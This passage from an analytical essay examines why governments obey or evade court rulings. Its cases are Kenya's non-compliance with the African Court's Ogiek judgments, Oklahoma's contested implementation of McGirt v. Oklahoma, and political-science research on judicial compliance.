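Some of the Ogiek turned to a Kenyan court for protection. In May 2024 the Environment and Land Court in Nakuru dismissed their claim because the Mau was legally a public forest. The government now had two conflicting rulings, and it acted much faster on the one that favoured it. It held public meetings on how to carry out the Nakuru decision, and in April 2025 officials began marking boundaries in the forest. The Ogiek said this threatened the rights of more than 8,500 people, according to The Standard's *Government cites financial constraints,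 political reshuffles in Ogiek case delay*.

### The first compliance ruling

The African Court called Kenya to a compliance hearing on 12 November 2024. Kenya's lawyers asked for at least three more months to write the progress report that had been due in June 2023. The judges gave them ninety days. The report arrived three weeks before the new hearing date, 4 June 2025.

Kenya admitted that it had not fully carried out the judgments. Its lawyers blamed the cost, the complicated history of the land and conflicting Kenyan laws. They also excused the delay by pointing out that states often took eight to eleven years to comply with Inter-American rulings. When the judges repeatedly asked why Kenya had not even published the judgments, its lawyers cited the change of government in 2022. Publication would have cost very little and displaced nobody, so the failure to publish is better evidence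 of unwillingness than the delay over land.

On 4 December 2025 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Kenya had not complied. It reported that Kenya had paid none of the compensation, had not finished identifying or titling the land, and had not begun talks about the leases. ESCR-Net writes that Kenya had implemented nothing, but the Court described Kenya's compliance with the 2017 judgment as partial.

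Claridge thinks this ruling changed the Court's role. The Court had never before decided whether a state had obeyed one of its judgments, and no treaty expressly gives it that power. The judges reasoned that a court that can order remedies must be able to check that states carry them out, and that they could hardly report to the AU on compliance without assessing it. They also held that Kenya could not use its own laws as an excuse. Governments that say they are complying can now expect the judges to check.

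The Court declined to use the strongest measures available to it. The Ogiek's side asked it to report Kenya to the AU's heads of state and to issue an urgent order against further evictions, and it did neither. The judges refused the urgent order on the grounds that Kenya's compliance with the existing orders would solve the problem, although the same ruling found that Kenya had not complied. The refusal may have made little difference to the Ogiek, since the Inter-American Court had issued such an order for Awas Tingni in 2002 and settlers came anyway. On money and land, the Court mostly repeated its earlier orders and added the word "immediately". It gave Kenya six months to submit a detailed plan with timelines and the institutions responsible. Claridge wrote in 2026 that Kenya's report was still pending, and concluded that enforcement continues to depend on political will.

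On 5 June 2026, the day after the deadline, *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting* (Mbenywe, 2026) quoted an Ogiek leader, John Samorai, who saw "no meaningful or positive shifts" in land rights since the rulings. That August, President William Ruto declared the Mau evictions issue closed. *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that people evicted from the forest in Narok South received a total of 2.6 billion shillings, about sixteen times what the Court had awarded the Ogiek. Even if some recipients were Ogiek, this was not the collective payment the judges had ordered. The payments suggest that cost was not Kenya's main objection, since Ruto was willing to compensate people for losing their homes in the forest, whereas the Court had told him to return forest land.

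### What the compliance figures count

The African Court reported in 2021 that states had fully complied with only 7 per cent of its judgments up to 2020. Lawyers told Mongabay that this figure was probably inaccurate, because nobody officially tracked compliance and many of the judgments were too vague to measure. Mongabay found that the Court's 2023 activity report had no update on 52 of the 57 applications it mentioned, because the states had not sent progress reports. The missing reports do not prove that those states disobeyed, although a government that had complied would have good reason to tell the Court.

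The Inter-American Court keeps better records. Mongabay calculated in 2024 that it was still monitoring 296 cases, about 80 per cent of the total. A case stays open until the state has carried out every order, so the open cases may include some in which the government paid the victims and apologised years ago. But the figure can also make compliance look better than it is, since Awas Tingni is among the closed cases.

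These figures cover all kinds of human rights cases, most of which have nothing to do with land. They also reflect a single point in time, and compliance can change. Rachel Murray, who directs the Human Rights Implementation Centre at the University of Bristol, told Mongabay that Kenya might have seemed to be complying a year before she spoke but was evicting people again by November 2023.

### Whether the judgments helped anyway

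Gómez Isa argues that counting how often states comply with judgments misses much of what the judgments do. A judgment may change public opinion or government policy, and it may put people who had little standing with the state in a stronger position to deal with it.

His best evidence is Law 445. A bill on indigenous land had been before Nicaragua's legislature since September 2000 without the government's support. The judgment gave the bill's backers an argument that the government found hard to dismiss, and the law borrowed some of the Court's wording. It also helped that the bill's main opponent, former president Arnoldo Alemán, had lost power in a corruption scandal. Many other communities benefited. *Challenges for the protection of Nicaragua's indigenous environmental defenders* (Acosta, 2026) reports that the state titled 23 indigenous territories between 2005 and 2011. Settlers have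 invaded many of those too. A resident of the region told La Prensa (2024) that settlers had renamed the community of Sansawás "Nueva Jerusalén".

Kenya has no equivalent of Law 445. Kenyan law already allowed communities to own land collectively, but the Nakuru court held that the Mau was public forest, seven years after the African Court recognised it as Ogiek land.

A judgment can also help people bargain if someone in power wants something from them. Ortega wanted votes on the Atlantic coast, and YATAMA could use the Awas Tingni ruling to specify what it wanted in return. The Sawhoyamaxa used their judgment to defend an occupation and won a vote for the return of their own land, while the Yakye Axa, who had waited, got substitute land. Two communities are too few to show that occupation works better, and the Sawhoyamaxa suffered violence for occupying the land.

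Publicity has helped the Ogiek less. The international press covered the 2023 evictions, but the people evicted were still homeless when their lawyers described the events to the Court in 2025. The compliance ruling may have had more effect on compensation. In November 2026 Kenya's Treasury published draft rules for the community fund, in English and Ogiek, according to Radio Generation's *Treasury seeks public views on Sh157.85m Ogiek community fund*. It scheduled public meetings for 8 and 9 December. Kenya had told the Court in June 2025 that it was already working on the fund, so the ruling may only have sped up that work. The Standard's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* notes that the money remains unpaid and that comments are open until 15 December 2026.

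The Ogiek have meanwhile done much of the preparation for getting their land back. Their ten communities have agreed on boundaries and begun mapping them, drawn up lists of members, and written rules for protecting the forest. Some have already asked the land registry to register their land.

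## Since 2020: Oklahoma after McGirt

In 2020, the US Supreme Court ruled in McGirt that a large area around Tulsa was still a reservation. Oklahoma's own courts had to apply the ruling in criminal cases already before them, and the state's prosecutors need a judge to put anyone in prison. Kenya's government, by contrast, could go on managing the Mau Forest without judges' help after the African Court declared it Ogiek land.

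The reservation belonged to the Muscogee Nation, also called the Creek. In the 1830s the United States moved the Muscogee there from Georgia and Alabama and promised them by treaty a permanent home under their own government. Around 1900 Congress abolished their courts and pressed them to divide the land into individually owned lots, many of which outsiders later bought. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and acted as if the reservation no longer existed, prosecuting Muscogee citizens like anyone else.

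An Oklahoma court convicted Jimcy McGirt, a citizen of the Seminole Nation, of three serious sexual offences committed on Muscogee land. He argued that the state had no right to try him because, under the Major Crimes Act of 1885, only the federal government can prosecute Indians for certain serious crimes in Indian country. That legal term covers all land inside a reservation, including land that non-Indians own. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four.

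Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that only Congress could end a reservation and that it had to do so clearly. Congress had the power to break its promise to the Muscogee, but none of its statutes had ended their reservation. Oklahoma pointed to a century of state prosecutions and white settlement. Gorsuch replied that if a state could nullify a reservation by encroaching on it for long enough, tribal rights would depend on "the very neighbors who might be least inclined to respect them". The federal government, which had made the treaties with the Muscogee, had sided with Oklahoma in the case.

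### What the ruling did by itself

A court can void a conviction by itself if it is willing to. Georgia's court refused even to record the Supreme Court's order in Worcester in 1832, but Oklahoma's highest criminal court complied with the McGirt ruling. Although it had previously rejected McGirt's argument, it applied the Supreme Court's reasoning to the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations too, and reversed many convictions. About two million people live in the area that the courts recognised as Indian country, and most of them are not Indians.

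The ruling reopened fewer old cases than it might have. Oklahoma had warned that thousands of prisoners were waiting to challenge their convictions. Gorsuch thought many would rather finish a state sentence than risk a longer federal one, and that procedural rules would stop others. The state's criminal appeals court later held that defendants could waive a *McGirt* claim and that the ruling did not apply retroactively, which protected convictions that were already final.

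But judges who void a conviction cannot prosecute the defendant again. Federal prosecutors had to take over the major crimes, and the tribes had to handle most of the lesser ones. Gorsuch accepted that federal prosecutors might have too few staff at first while Oklahoma had too many, but he expected the imbalance to be temporary.

It had not done so by late 2021. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) cited the state's estimate that it would have to hand over more than 18,000 cases a year. The Justice Department was opening only 22 per cent of the felony cases police referred to it in Oklahoma's eastern federal district, and 31 per cent in the northern district. It admitted that many people might escape punishment because it lacked resources. These figures come from a budget request to Congress, so the department had a reason to stress the shortage, but they also exposed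 its failure to bring cases.

Tribal courts expanded quickly. KGOU, an Oklahoma public radio station, reported that the Choctaw Nation's caseload rose from about 400 a year to more than 4,500. The increase shows that the tribe took on the work, but not how well its courts handled the cases.

Police forces also needed agreements with each other. An officer who stops a driver in eastern Oklahoma may not know whether the driver is a tribal citizen, and therefore which government's law applies. The Choctaw Nation has more than 75 cross-deputization agreements, which let tribal and local officers enforce each other's laws. The Supreme Court did not order anyone to sign such agreements, and where a sheriff refuses, a tribe has to rely on its own officers or federal ones.

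### Castro-Huerta gives the state some power back

Victor Manuel Castro-Huerta, who is not an Indian, lived in Tulsa with his five-year-old Cherokee stepdaughter. In 2015 she was taken to a hospital weighing 19 pounds. A state court sentenced him to 35 years for neglect. After *McGirt*, Oklahoma's criminal appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought only the federal government could try a non-Indian for a crime against an Indian in Indian country. Castro-Huerta then accepted a federal plea deal for seven years, followed by removal from the United States.

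Oklahoma appealed and won by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that the state and the federal government could both prosecute such crimes. He reasoned that Indian country is part of the surrounding state, which can therefore prosecute crimes there unless federal law or tribal self-government prevents it. He wrote that in the nineteenth century the Court had abandoned Marshall's view in *Worcester* that Indian territory was separate from the state. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, described the decision as reversing the presumption against state jurisdiction.

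Gorsuch dissented, joined by the three other remaining members of the *McGirt* majority. He wrote, "Where this Court once stood firm, today it wilts." Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, voted with Oklahoma. By then the federal government had changed sides and argued against the state.

Oklahoma narrowed *McGirt* lawfully in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), by appealing a loss in its own court to the U.S. Supreme Court and winning. The ruling also eased the shortage of federal prosecutors, because the state could again try non-Indians, who are most of eastern Oklahoma's population, for crimes against Indians. It did not let the state try Indians for major crimes. Justice Kavanaugh expressly left open whether a state could prosecute an Indian for a crime against a non-Indian, so lawyers have continued to argue about lesser crimes by Indians.

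| Accused | Crime on the reservation | Who can prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian of any tribe | A major crime, such as murder | The federal government, but not the state |
| A citizen of the reservation's own tribe | A minor crime | The tribe; Oklahoma's governor says the state can too |
| A citizen of another tribe | A minor crime | The tribe; Tulsa's district attorney says he can too |
| A non-Indian | A crime against an Indian | The federal government and, since 2022, the state; the tribe in a few kinds of case |
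| A non-Indian | A crime against a non-Indian | The state |

### Taxes, city courts and pollution

In *McGirt*, the Court held that the Muscogee reservation existed for purposes of the Major Crimes Act. Gorsuch noted that many civil laws borrow the same definition of Indian country, but said their effect was not before the Court. State officials used that limit to argue that the ruling did not change other areas of law.

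Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who worked for the tribal government on tribal land, claimed an exemption from state income tax. Oklahoma's tax code exempts tribal citizens who live and earn their income in their own tribe's Indian country. An administrative judge agreed with her, but the state's tax commission overruled the judge, saying that her home stood on ordinary private land and that *McGirt* did not apply to taxes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court upheld the state's power to tax her. On 6 April 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review the case, which left the state ruling in place but did not mean the justices agreed with it.

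The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Has Another Tribal Sovereignty Test on Its Hands* accuses state officials of going to great lengths to avoid applying *McGirt*. The tax commission's reading seems strained, because the federal definition of Indian country includes private land inside a reservation. But the commission was under no order to exempt Stroble, and she could challenge its decision in court. Its conduct resembles nonacquiescence, the practice in which a federal agency obeys a ruling only in the case it lost.

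Governor Kevin Stitt opposed a settlement between Tulsa and the Muscogee Nation. The Nation sued the city in 2023 for prosecuting tribal members, and in June 2025 the two sides agreed that Tulsa would leave municipal cases against Indian defendants to the Nation. Stitt had tried to join the lawsuit more than a year after it began, but in March 2026 a federal judge, John Russell, refused to let him in. According to KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge decides state cannot intervene in Tulsa, Muscogee Nation settlement* (2026), Russell found that Stitt had waited too long and that the city had adequately represented the state's interests.

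Two months later Oklahoma's Supreme Court held the settlement invalid because neither the governor nor the legislature had approved it, Owens (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Tulsa can presumably still choose not to bring such cases, but without a binding agreement a later mayor could resume them. The decision also lets a governor who opposes *McGirt* block a settlement meant to implement the ruling.

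The dispute over pollution depended more on the president. In 2005 Congress had added to a transport bill a last-minute clause letting Oklahoma run federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programmes in Indian country. After *McGirt*, the state asked to run 26 of them, including those for clean air and drinking water. The first Trump administration approved the request in 2020, and President Joe Biden withdrew the approval the next year. In January 2025 the EPA approved it again on condition that the state consult the tribes. That May, with Trump back in office, it dropped the condition.

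The Pawnee Nation sued, arguing that the 2005 clause had expired in 2009 and that the EPA should have kept the consultation requirement. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 against the tribe in October 2026. *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma* (Wild, 2026) explains that the ruling lets the state keep regulating without consulting the tribes, which makes its headline misleading. In dissent, Judge Richard Federico wrote that the majority had failed to protect tribal sovereignty. Here too officials acted under a statute and a court upheld their actions, so the tribe's loss did not result from official disobedience. Congress could restore the duty to consult, and a later administration could try to.

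### Two instructions to one hunter

Two of Oklahoma's top officials interpreted the same law in opposite ways in the dispute over hunting. The Muscogee, Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole, known as the Five Tribes, issue their own hunting and fishing licences and have agreed to honour each other's across their reservations. In October 2025 the Oklahoma Department of Wildlife Conservation ordered its game wardens to ticket tribal citizens who hunted or fished without a state licence, except on land the federal government holds in trust for Indians. The order covered most of the reservations' land, because only scattered parts are held in trust.

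The department said it was following two recent court decisions, *Stroble* and *Stitt v. Tulsa*, the latter a case about criminal jurisdiction. Some tribal leaders blamed the governor, who had refused to renew the state's hunting and fishing agreements with the tribes.

A few weeks later Attorney General Gentner Drummond promised to dismiss any cases that came from the tickets. Oklahoma voters elect the attorney general separately, so Stitt could not replace him. In November Drummond wrote to the department's director, Wade Free, that nobody disputed the tribes' power to enforce their own codes against Indians on their land, and that tribal prosecutions would stand however the law developed. Stitt responded by appointing a special prosecutor, Russell Cochran, to take the cases Drummond would not. Stitt maintained that the state could prosecute Indians for any crime not covered by the Major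 Crimes Act.

In December Drummond issued a formal opinion that the state's wildlife code did not override the tribes' authority, and that neither court decision allowed wardens to enforce it against Indians on reservations. Stitt and the wildlife department asked Oklahoma's Supreme Court to strike down the opinion, but the court declined in March 2026. KGOU's *Oklahoma Supreme Court weighs in on tribal hunting, fishing rights dispute* quotes Drummond as calling this a rejection of Stitt's "unlawful campaign against tribal citizens exercising their long-held rights". The court had not gone that far. Justice Travis Jett wrote that the federal court might disagree with Drummond and that its decision would settle the question.

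The Muscogee Nation had already sued Free and Cochran in federal court on 5 January to stop the tickets and prosecutions. Other tribes brought similar suits. According to KGOU's *Muscogee Nation wages its own legal battle against state officials* (2026), the filings include the account of Trey Downum, a Muscogee citizen whose family eats the game he hunts. He bought state licences for his two older children before *McGirt*, but not for his youngest daughter, because he thought the ruling protected her right to hunt.

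Downum then asked a game warden he knew, who said he would write a ticket for any animal taken without a state licence or tag outside trust land and similar Indian-owned land. A month later, Downum reported to the state a deer killed on the reservation. He told the court that he did not know which government's laws applied to him.

A murder prosecution has to go through a trial and probably an appeal, so a defendant can invoke *McGirt* before the state can keep him in prison for long. A ticket can push a hunter to buy a licence without a judge's involvement, even if he would win in court, because he may decide that a licence costs less than a lawyer. Drummond could drop the cases but could not stop wardens from writing tickets or the governor from finding another prosecutor. An injunction against the department could settle the matter more quickly, because any warden who wrote another ticket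 would risk contempt.

*Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says* (Owens, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the suits go ahead in June 2026. The judge found that the tribes had "colorable claims", meaning claims plausible enough to hear, but did not decide whether they were right. The October 2025 order went against the attorney general's reading of federal law, but it did not violate a judgment about hunting. If a federal court rules for the tribes, wardens who keep writing tickets will be failing to comply with its ruling.

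### Stitt's case, and the replies

Stitt argued in The Wall Street Journal (2026), four days after the US Supreme Court turned down Stroble's appeal, that *McGirt* had moved the most serious crimes from the state to prosecutors who were not ready. He said that federal offices lacked staff, that tribal courts could impose sentences of no more than three years, and that victims faced new trials or might see their attackers go free. He also objected on principle that the law should apply to everyone "without regard to race or ancestry". He described a drug bust after which a Black man and a white man went to prison while an Indian walked free.

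When the court upheld the EPA's decision that October, Stitt said in a statement published by Tulsa Today that extending a narrow criminal ruling to every area of law would tear the state apart. He promised to enforce "one set of rules fairly for everyone".

Stitt's point about public safety is well supported for the first years. The federal government was opening cases on fewer than a third of felony referrals, and Castro-Huerta's sentence fell by 28 years. But the three-year limit matters less than he suggests, because it does not apply in the federal courts that try major crimes. It does matter when federal prosecutors decline a serious case and leave it to the tribe. More federal prosecutors and better-funded tribal courts would help with that.

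Oklahoma's own judges extended the reasoning of *McGirt* to four more reservations, so Stitt is wrong that every major case since the decision has narrowed it. Because the judges also protected final convictions, as Stitt acknowledges, the fear of emptying the prisons is no longer a strong argument.

The usual answer to his argument about race, as in the Washington fishing dispute, is that the tribes' rights come from treaties between governments. Gorsuch remarked in *McGirt* that the old policy of one law for all "irrespective of race" had included forcibly closing the tribes' courts. The treaties are a reason to try a Muscogee citizen in a different court from his neighbour, but not a reason to let either go unpunished. In Stitt's drug case, a federal or tribal prosecutor could presumably have charged the third man.

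Drummond replies that the state and the tribes managed wildlife together for decades and that federal law is settled. He does not always side with the tribes. In 2024, after the Muscogee Nation charged a county jailer, Matthew Douglas, with assaulting a tribal officer, Drummond's office asked a federal court to stop the prosecution. Tribes can try non-Indians only for a few kinds of crime, such as domestic violence and, since 2022, assaults on tribal justice staff. According to NonDoc's *Choctaw Nation revises criminal code to note limited jurisdiction over non-Indians* (2026), the Muscogee were the first tribe to use the 2022 provision in this way.

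### The appeals court in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver heard two cases about the reach of *McGirt*. Pablo (2026) previewed them that morning in *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*. In one, the Muscogee Nation wants to stop Tulsa's district attorney, Steve Kunzweiler, from prosecuting Indians of other tribes for minor crimes in the part of the city on its reservation. A federal judge ruled for Kunzweiler in 2025. In October 2026 the state legislature gave his legal team $500,000 from a fund for litigation with tribes. The Muscogee chief, David Hill, criticised the decision.

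Kannon Shanmugam, who had won *Castro-Huerta* for Oklahoma, represented the Tulsa officials. He argued that Indians from other tribes resemble non-Indians because they cannot vote in Muscogee elections. The Nation's lawyer, Riyaz Kanji, replied that Congress had rejected this distinction in 1991. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1990 that tribes could not try Indians who were not their members, and Congress then restored that power.

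The 1991 law strongly supports the Nation's power to prosecute, but it does not obviously stop the state from prosecuting too. After *Castro-Huerta*, two governments can share jurisdiction, so Kanji also has to persuade the judges that a state prosecution would conflict with federal law or tribal self-government.

The judges seemed to favour the Nation. Public Radio Tulsa's *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction* (2026) reported that Judge David Ebel repeatedly asked Shanmugam to define "Indian" and cut him off when he did not, and that two judges praised Kanji's argument. Kanji told them his opponent was "one district attorney and one sheriff in one county", and that most local governments on the reservation were cooperating. Kanji was the Nation's advocate, but Tulsa's attempted settlement supports his account.

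In the other case, the Osage Nation asked the court to reopen a 2010 ruling that Congress had ended its reservation, in a dispute that began in 2001 over state income tax. KJRH's *Osage Nation challenges 2010 reservation ruling in federal appeals court* reported that Garry Gaskins, the state's solicitor general in Drummond's office, opposed the tribe, arguing that the Osage statutes differ from the Muscogee ones. A similar difference had decided a case in March, when the same court held that an 1891 statute ended the Citizen Potawatomi reservation. According to KGOU's *Tenth Circuit ruling confirms Citizen Potawatomi Nation reservation is disestablished*, the tribe took no part in that case, which a convicted man had brought to challenge his state prosecution.

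The court did not rule on either case that day. Even if it reopens the 2010 judgment, it may wait for another hearing to decide whether the Osage still have a reservation.

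## What research says about when governments obey courts

Oklahoma's judges threw out convictions because of *McGirt*, but the state's game wardens kept writing tickets. Political scientists and lawyers have several explanations for why governments obey some court orders and evade others. Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of dispute, such as school segregation in the American South and routine lawsuits in Costa Rica.

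### Allies in government

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) is one of the most pessimistic accounts. Rosenberg, a political scientist, argued that US courts seldom bring about major social change by themselves, because politicians choose the judges and courts depend on others to carry out their orders. His main example was school segregation, which the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let federal officials withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1965 it approved large sums for schools. By 1972 the share of Black children in school with white children was above 90 per cent.

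These figures are consistent with a larger role for the courts than Rosenberg allowed. The share of Black children in the South who attended school with white children rose from about a third to more than four-fifths between 1968 and 1970, when the Supreme Court was telling southern school boards to stop delaying. But by then the judges had the support of a statute and federal money, much as Judge Boldt had the support of federal boats.

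Michael McCann replied to Rosenberg in *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women. Although appeals courts turned against the campaigners' legal theory in the mid-1980s, activists told McCann that suing had helped them recruit members, attract reporters and press employers to raise wages. On this view, a lawsuit can be useful even if no judge's order takes effect. Nicaragua's Law 445, which grew partly out of the Awas Tingni judgment, is a good example. But the people McCann studied had other ways to apply pressure. Union members, for example, could strike or vote against a mayor, which the Cherokee could not do in Georgia.

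### Whether voters would notice

In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that crucifixes in the classrooms of non-denominational state schools violated religious freedom. Bavaria, where the crosses were popular, soon passed a law that kept them on the wall and let parents object. The case is the lead example in Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*. In his model, a government has reason to fear defying a court only if voters would notice the defiance and care enough to punish it. Bavarians could see that the crosses were still up, but the government expected most of its voters to approve.

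A government can evade even a ruling that voters support if the subject is so technical that few people can tell what it has done. Judges can anticipate this. Vanberg found that public opinion, the interests of the governing majority and the visibility of evasion all strongly influence judges' decisions. A court's record of obedience may therefore make it look more powerful than it is, because its judges avoided some orders they expected the government to ignore. Chief Justice Marshall may have been avoiding such an order in 1831, when he questioned whether restraining Georgia was a task for a court.

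Vanberg's model implies that a small people whose neighbours want its land can expect little help from publicity, because the voters who hear about the government's defiance may profit from it. Publicity may help more in disputes that few voters care about either way. Costa Rica offers a test, because its constitutional court, known as Sala IV, hears many ordinary claims against public agencies. Eduardo Vargas, who uses a wheelchair, sued for access ramps, and in March 2007 the judges ordered the culture ministry to provide access at all its museums. Nearly four years later, The Tico Times used his case as an example in *Sala IV rulings not being enforced* (2011).

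The court later began to publicise data on which agencies were complying. Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell, in *A public strategy for compliance monitoring*, compared orders issued just before and just after a press conference about these data. On average, agencies carried out the later orders about two months faster. The press conference is a likely cause, since the orders came from the same court at nearly the same time, but it was a single event and something else could have changed that month. The study also concerns agencies that were slow to do fairly cheap things, and publicity might have sped up work of that kind, such as Vargas's ramps. The Ogiek have still not obtained their forest, despite the publicity about their case.

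Publicity works best when an order is clear enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. Earlier research had found that officials are less likely to carry out vague opinions than clear ones, and *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) examines why judges write vague ones anyway. Judges may not know which policy will work, so they leave the details to officials who know more, as a legislature does when it delegates to an agency. If they expect the government to disobey, a vague order can also hide the defiance and spare them a public defeat, but it removes much of the pressure to comply.

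Canada's Supreme Court left "moderate livelihood" undefined, which has had some of these effects, whether or not the justices intended them, whereas Judge Boldt's 50 per cent share made a breach easy to show. Clear terms did not secure compliance in Kenya, which also missed the specific deadlines in the African Court's second Ogiek judgment. Staton and Romero (2019) add in *Rational Remedies* that non-compliance does not necessarily mean that a court is weak, because it can be a natural part of how judges manage difficult policy problems. This explanation fits the Washington culverts case better than the Ogiek case.

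### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. His basic model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. Each group loses something by resisting the ruler, and resistance works only if both groups take part. When the ruler takes property from one group, the other must decide whether to help resist. It will probably stay quiet if it doubts that the victims will fight, and it has even less reason to resist if the ruler shares the proceeds with it. A ruler can therefore go on violating one group's rights indefinitely.

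The two groups can protect themselves if they agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and each expects the other to react to it. The ruler then holds back out of self-interest. A constitution or a court can help by stating where the limit lies.

Georgia's land lottery is close to a textbook case of sharing the proceeds, since white Georgians drew for Cherokee farms. Few of them had any reason to defend a boundary that kept them out. South Carolina's nullification of the tariff, by contrast, threatened the revenue and authority of a government that the other states also relied on, and Jackson could expect most of them to support him against it. The model explains well why the Cherokee had so few allies in Georgia. It is less useful for explaining how a people in that position could gain allies. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast concede that they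 cannot yet explain how to build legal order where none exists.

Their later theory explains how a court without police might influence a government. Ordinary people can punish a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate or by damaging his reputation, but they need a shared, public standard for when to do so. The Sámi activists who blockaded Norway's ministries could point to a unanimous Supreme Court judgment, and they timed their protest to the 500th day after it.

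Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that administrators also have to coordinate to resist a ruler who orders abuses. An administrator who refuses alone may lose the job, but many who refuse together can stop the policy. Well-known human rights laws let each of them predict what the others will do, so Dragu and Polborn think publicising such laws can improve compliance. If they are right, Kenya's failure to publish the Ogiek judgments did more harm than it seemed to, because a forest guard ordered to burn a house would have had little reason to think his colleagues knew a court had ruled against it.

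### Georgia's choice in numbers

Vanberg's and Weingast's models both assume that a government weighs its options, and a simple inequality captures most of that idea. Let C be what a government would lose by complying, p the chance that someone punishes it for defiance, and F the size of the penalty. The government defies the court when

C > p × F

These figures for Governor Lumpkin's position are invented to show how the inequality works. Suppose that in spring 1832 he would have lost 50 points of political support by releasing the missionaries, because that meant backing down to the Supreme Court, and 200 points if the federal government had intervened to free them. Jackson plainly did not want to intervene, so suppose the chance was 5 per cent. Lumpkin's expected loss from keeping the men in prison was then 0.05 × 200 = 10 points, far below 50, and he kept them there.

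By January 1833 Jackson was preparing to use force against South Carolina, and the missionaries could go back to the Supreme Court for a stronger order. Suppose these changes raised the chance of intervention to 40 per cent, making the expected penalty 0.4 × 200 = 80. Georgia's loss from complying had also fallen, say from 50 points to 20, because it could free the men as an act of mercy without admitting that the Court was right. That loss was now smaller than the expected penalty, so Lumpkin released them.

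With these numbers, the higher risk of intervention would have been enough to make Lumpkin give in even without the face-saving terms. But the terms cut his loss from giving in from 50 to 20, which lowered the chance of intervention needed to move him from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. A litigant who cannot make a threat more believable can sometimes get the same result by making it easier for the other side to give in, although the missionaries gave up their lawsuit to do this.

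Suppose Georgia's politicians would have lost 1,000 points by returning the land. They would have kept it even if a penalty of 200 points had been certain. The inequality thus explains how Georgia could release two prisoners and continue the land lottery.

The model explains this a little too easily, because nobody can observe p or F directly, and anyone who knows how a case ended can choose numbers that fit, as the numbers above do. A government is also seldom one person making one decision. Washington's Department of Fisheries tried to obey the Boldt decision until the state supreme court ruled that it could not. Other governments are willing to obey but cannot do the work in time, and a larger penalty would not make it possible to rebuild a thousand culverts by 2030. In the dockets that Parrillo (2019) examined, judges mainly struggled to find out why an agency had fallen short and whether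 it could do more.

The inequality also leaves out officials who obey courts because they think it is part of their job. General Crook released Standing Bear's group as soon as a judge ordered it, though his superiors wanted them sent south. The largest study of contempt against US agencies suggests that this motive is common.

### Contempt without punishment

Judges have rarely held federal agencies in contempt, so fear of punishment is probably not the main reason agencies obey courts. Parrillo's search found 82 suits in which a judge held an agency or official in contempt, though higher courts overturned some of these findings. The search turned up almost nothing from before 1945.

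Few agencies or officials were penalized in the end. Besides the thirteen attempts to fine agencies, judges fined individual officials in nine cases. In only three of those did the fines stand where the agency had truly disobeyed, and they ranged from $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars. In four cases a judge jailed a federal official or credibly threatened to, and none of the officials spent more than a few hours in custody. The closest call was in 1951, when the secretary of commerce was resisting a judgment and an appeals court came within two days of jailing him before Supreme Court justices stalled the order. The plaintiffs then settled at a steep discount. Justice Robert Jackson dissented and accused his colleagues of lacking the will to punish a lawbreaking government.

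State agencies face a greater risk from court penalties. In 1982 an appeals court upheld fines of $10,000 a day against Pennsylvania's welfare department, which paid more than $1.2 million and never got it back.

Yet federal agencies usually took contempt very seriously. Parrillo found that many agencies that had been ignoring an order quickly began to comply once a motion for contempt was filed. One report on the Environmental Protection Agency said that its managers took the threat personally, "even though the threat is not real." Parrillo attributes this to shame, which works partly through the Justice Department lawyers who represent the agencies and have reputations to protect before the same judges. He also thinks that judges avoid saying they will not impose penalties, since even a remote prospect of jail may influence an official.

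Unlike fines, shame depends on people believing that disobedience is rare, so a judge who makes many contempt findings may teach officials that disobedience is normal. It also depends on officials caring what the legal profession thinks of them. In 2018 Parrillo warned that party loyalty could become so strong that one side would refuse to see any shame in a contempt finding against its own people.

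### Counting disobedience since 2025

Something like this may now be happening in the United States. The New Republic reported that after a Minnesota judge fined a government lawyer early in 2026, the US attorney there called the fine "a lawless abuse of judicial power." Several groups have tried to count how often the second Trump administration has disobeyed federal courts, but their totals vary widely because they count different things.

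An early count by The Washington Post, in July 2025, covered 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration. In 57 of them, about a third, someone had accused officials of defying or frustrating the court. Accusations are a loose measure of defiance, since a plaintiff who thinks an agency is moving slowly can easily make one.

In an Associated Press article, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, Thanawala (2026) used a stricter test, counting only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the Trump administration was violating an order. There were at least 31 in the administration's first fifteen months, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. They covered layoffs, deportations, spending cuts and immigration practices. This count excludes more than 250 violations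 that judges found in individual immigration cases, such as keeping people locked up after their release dates.

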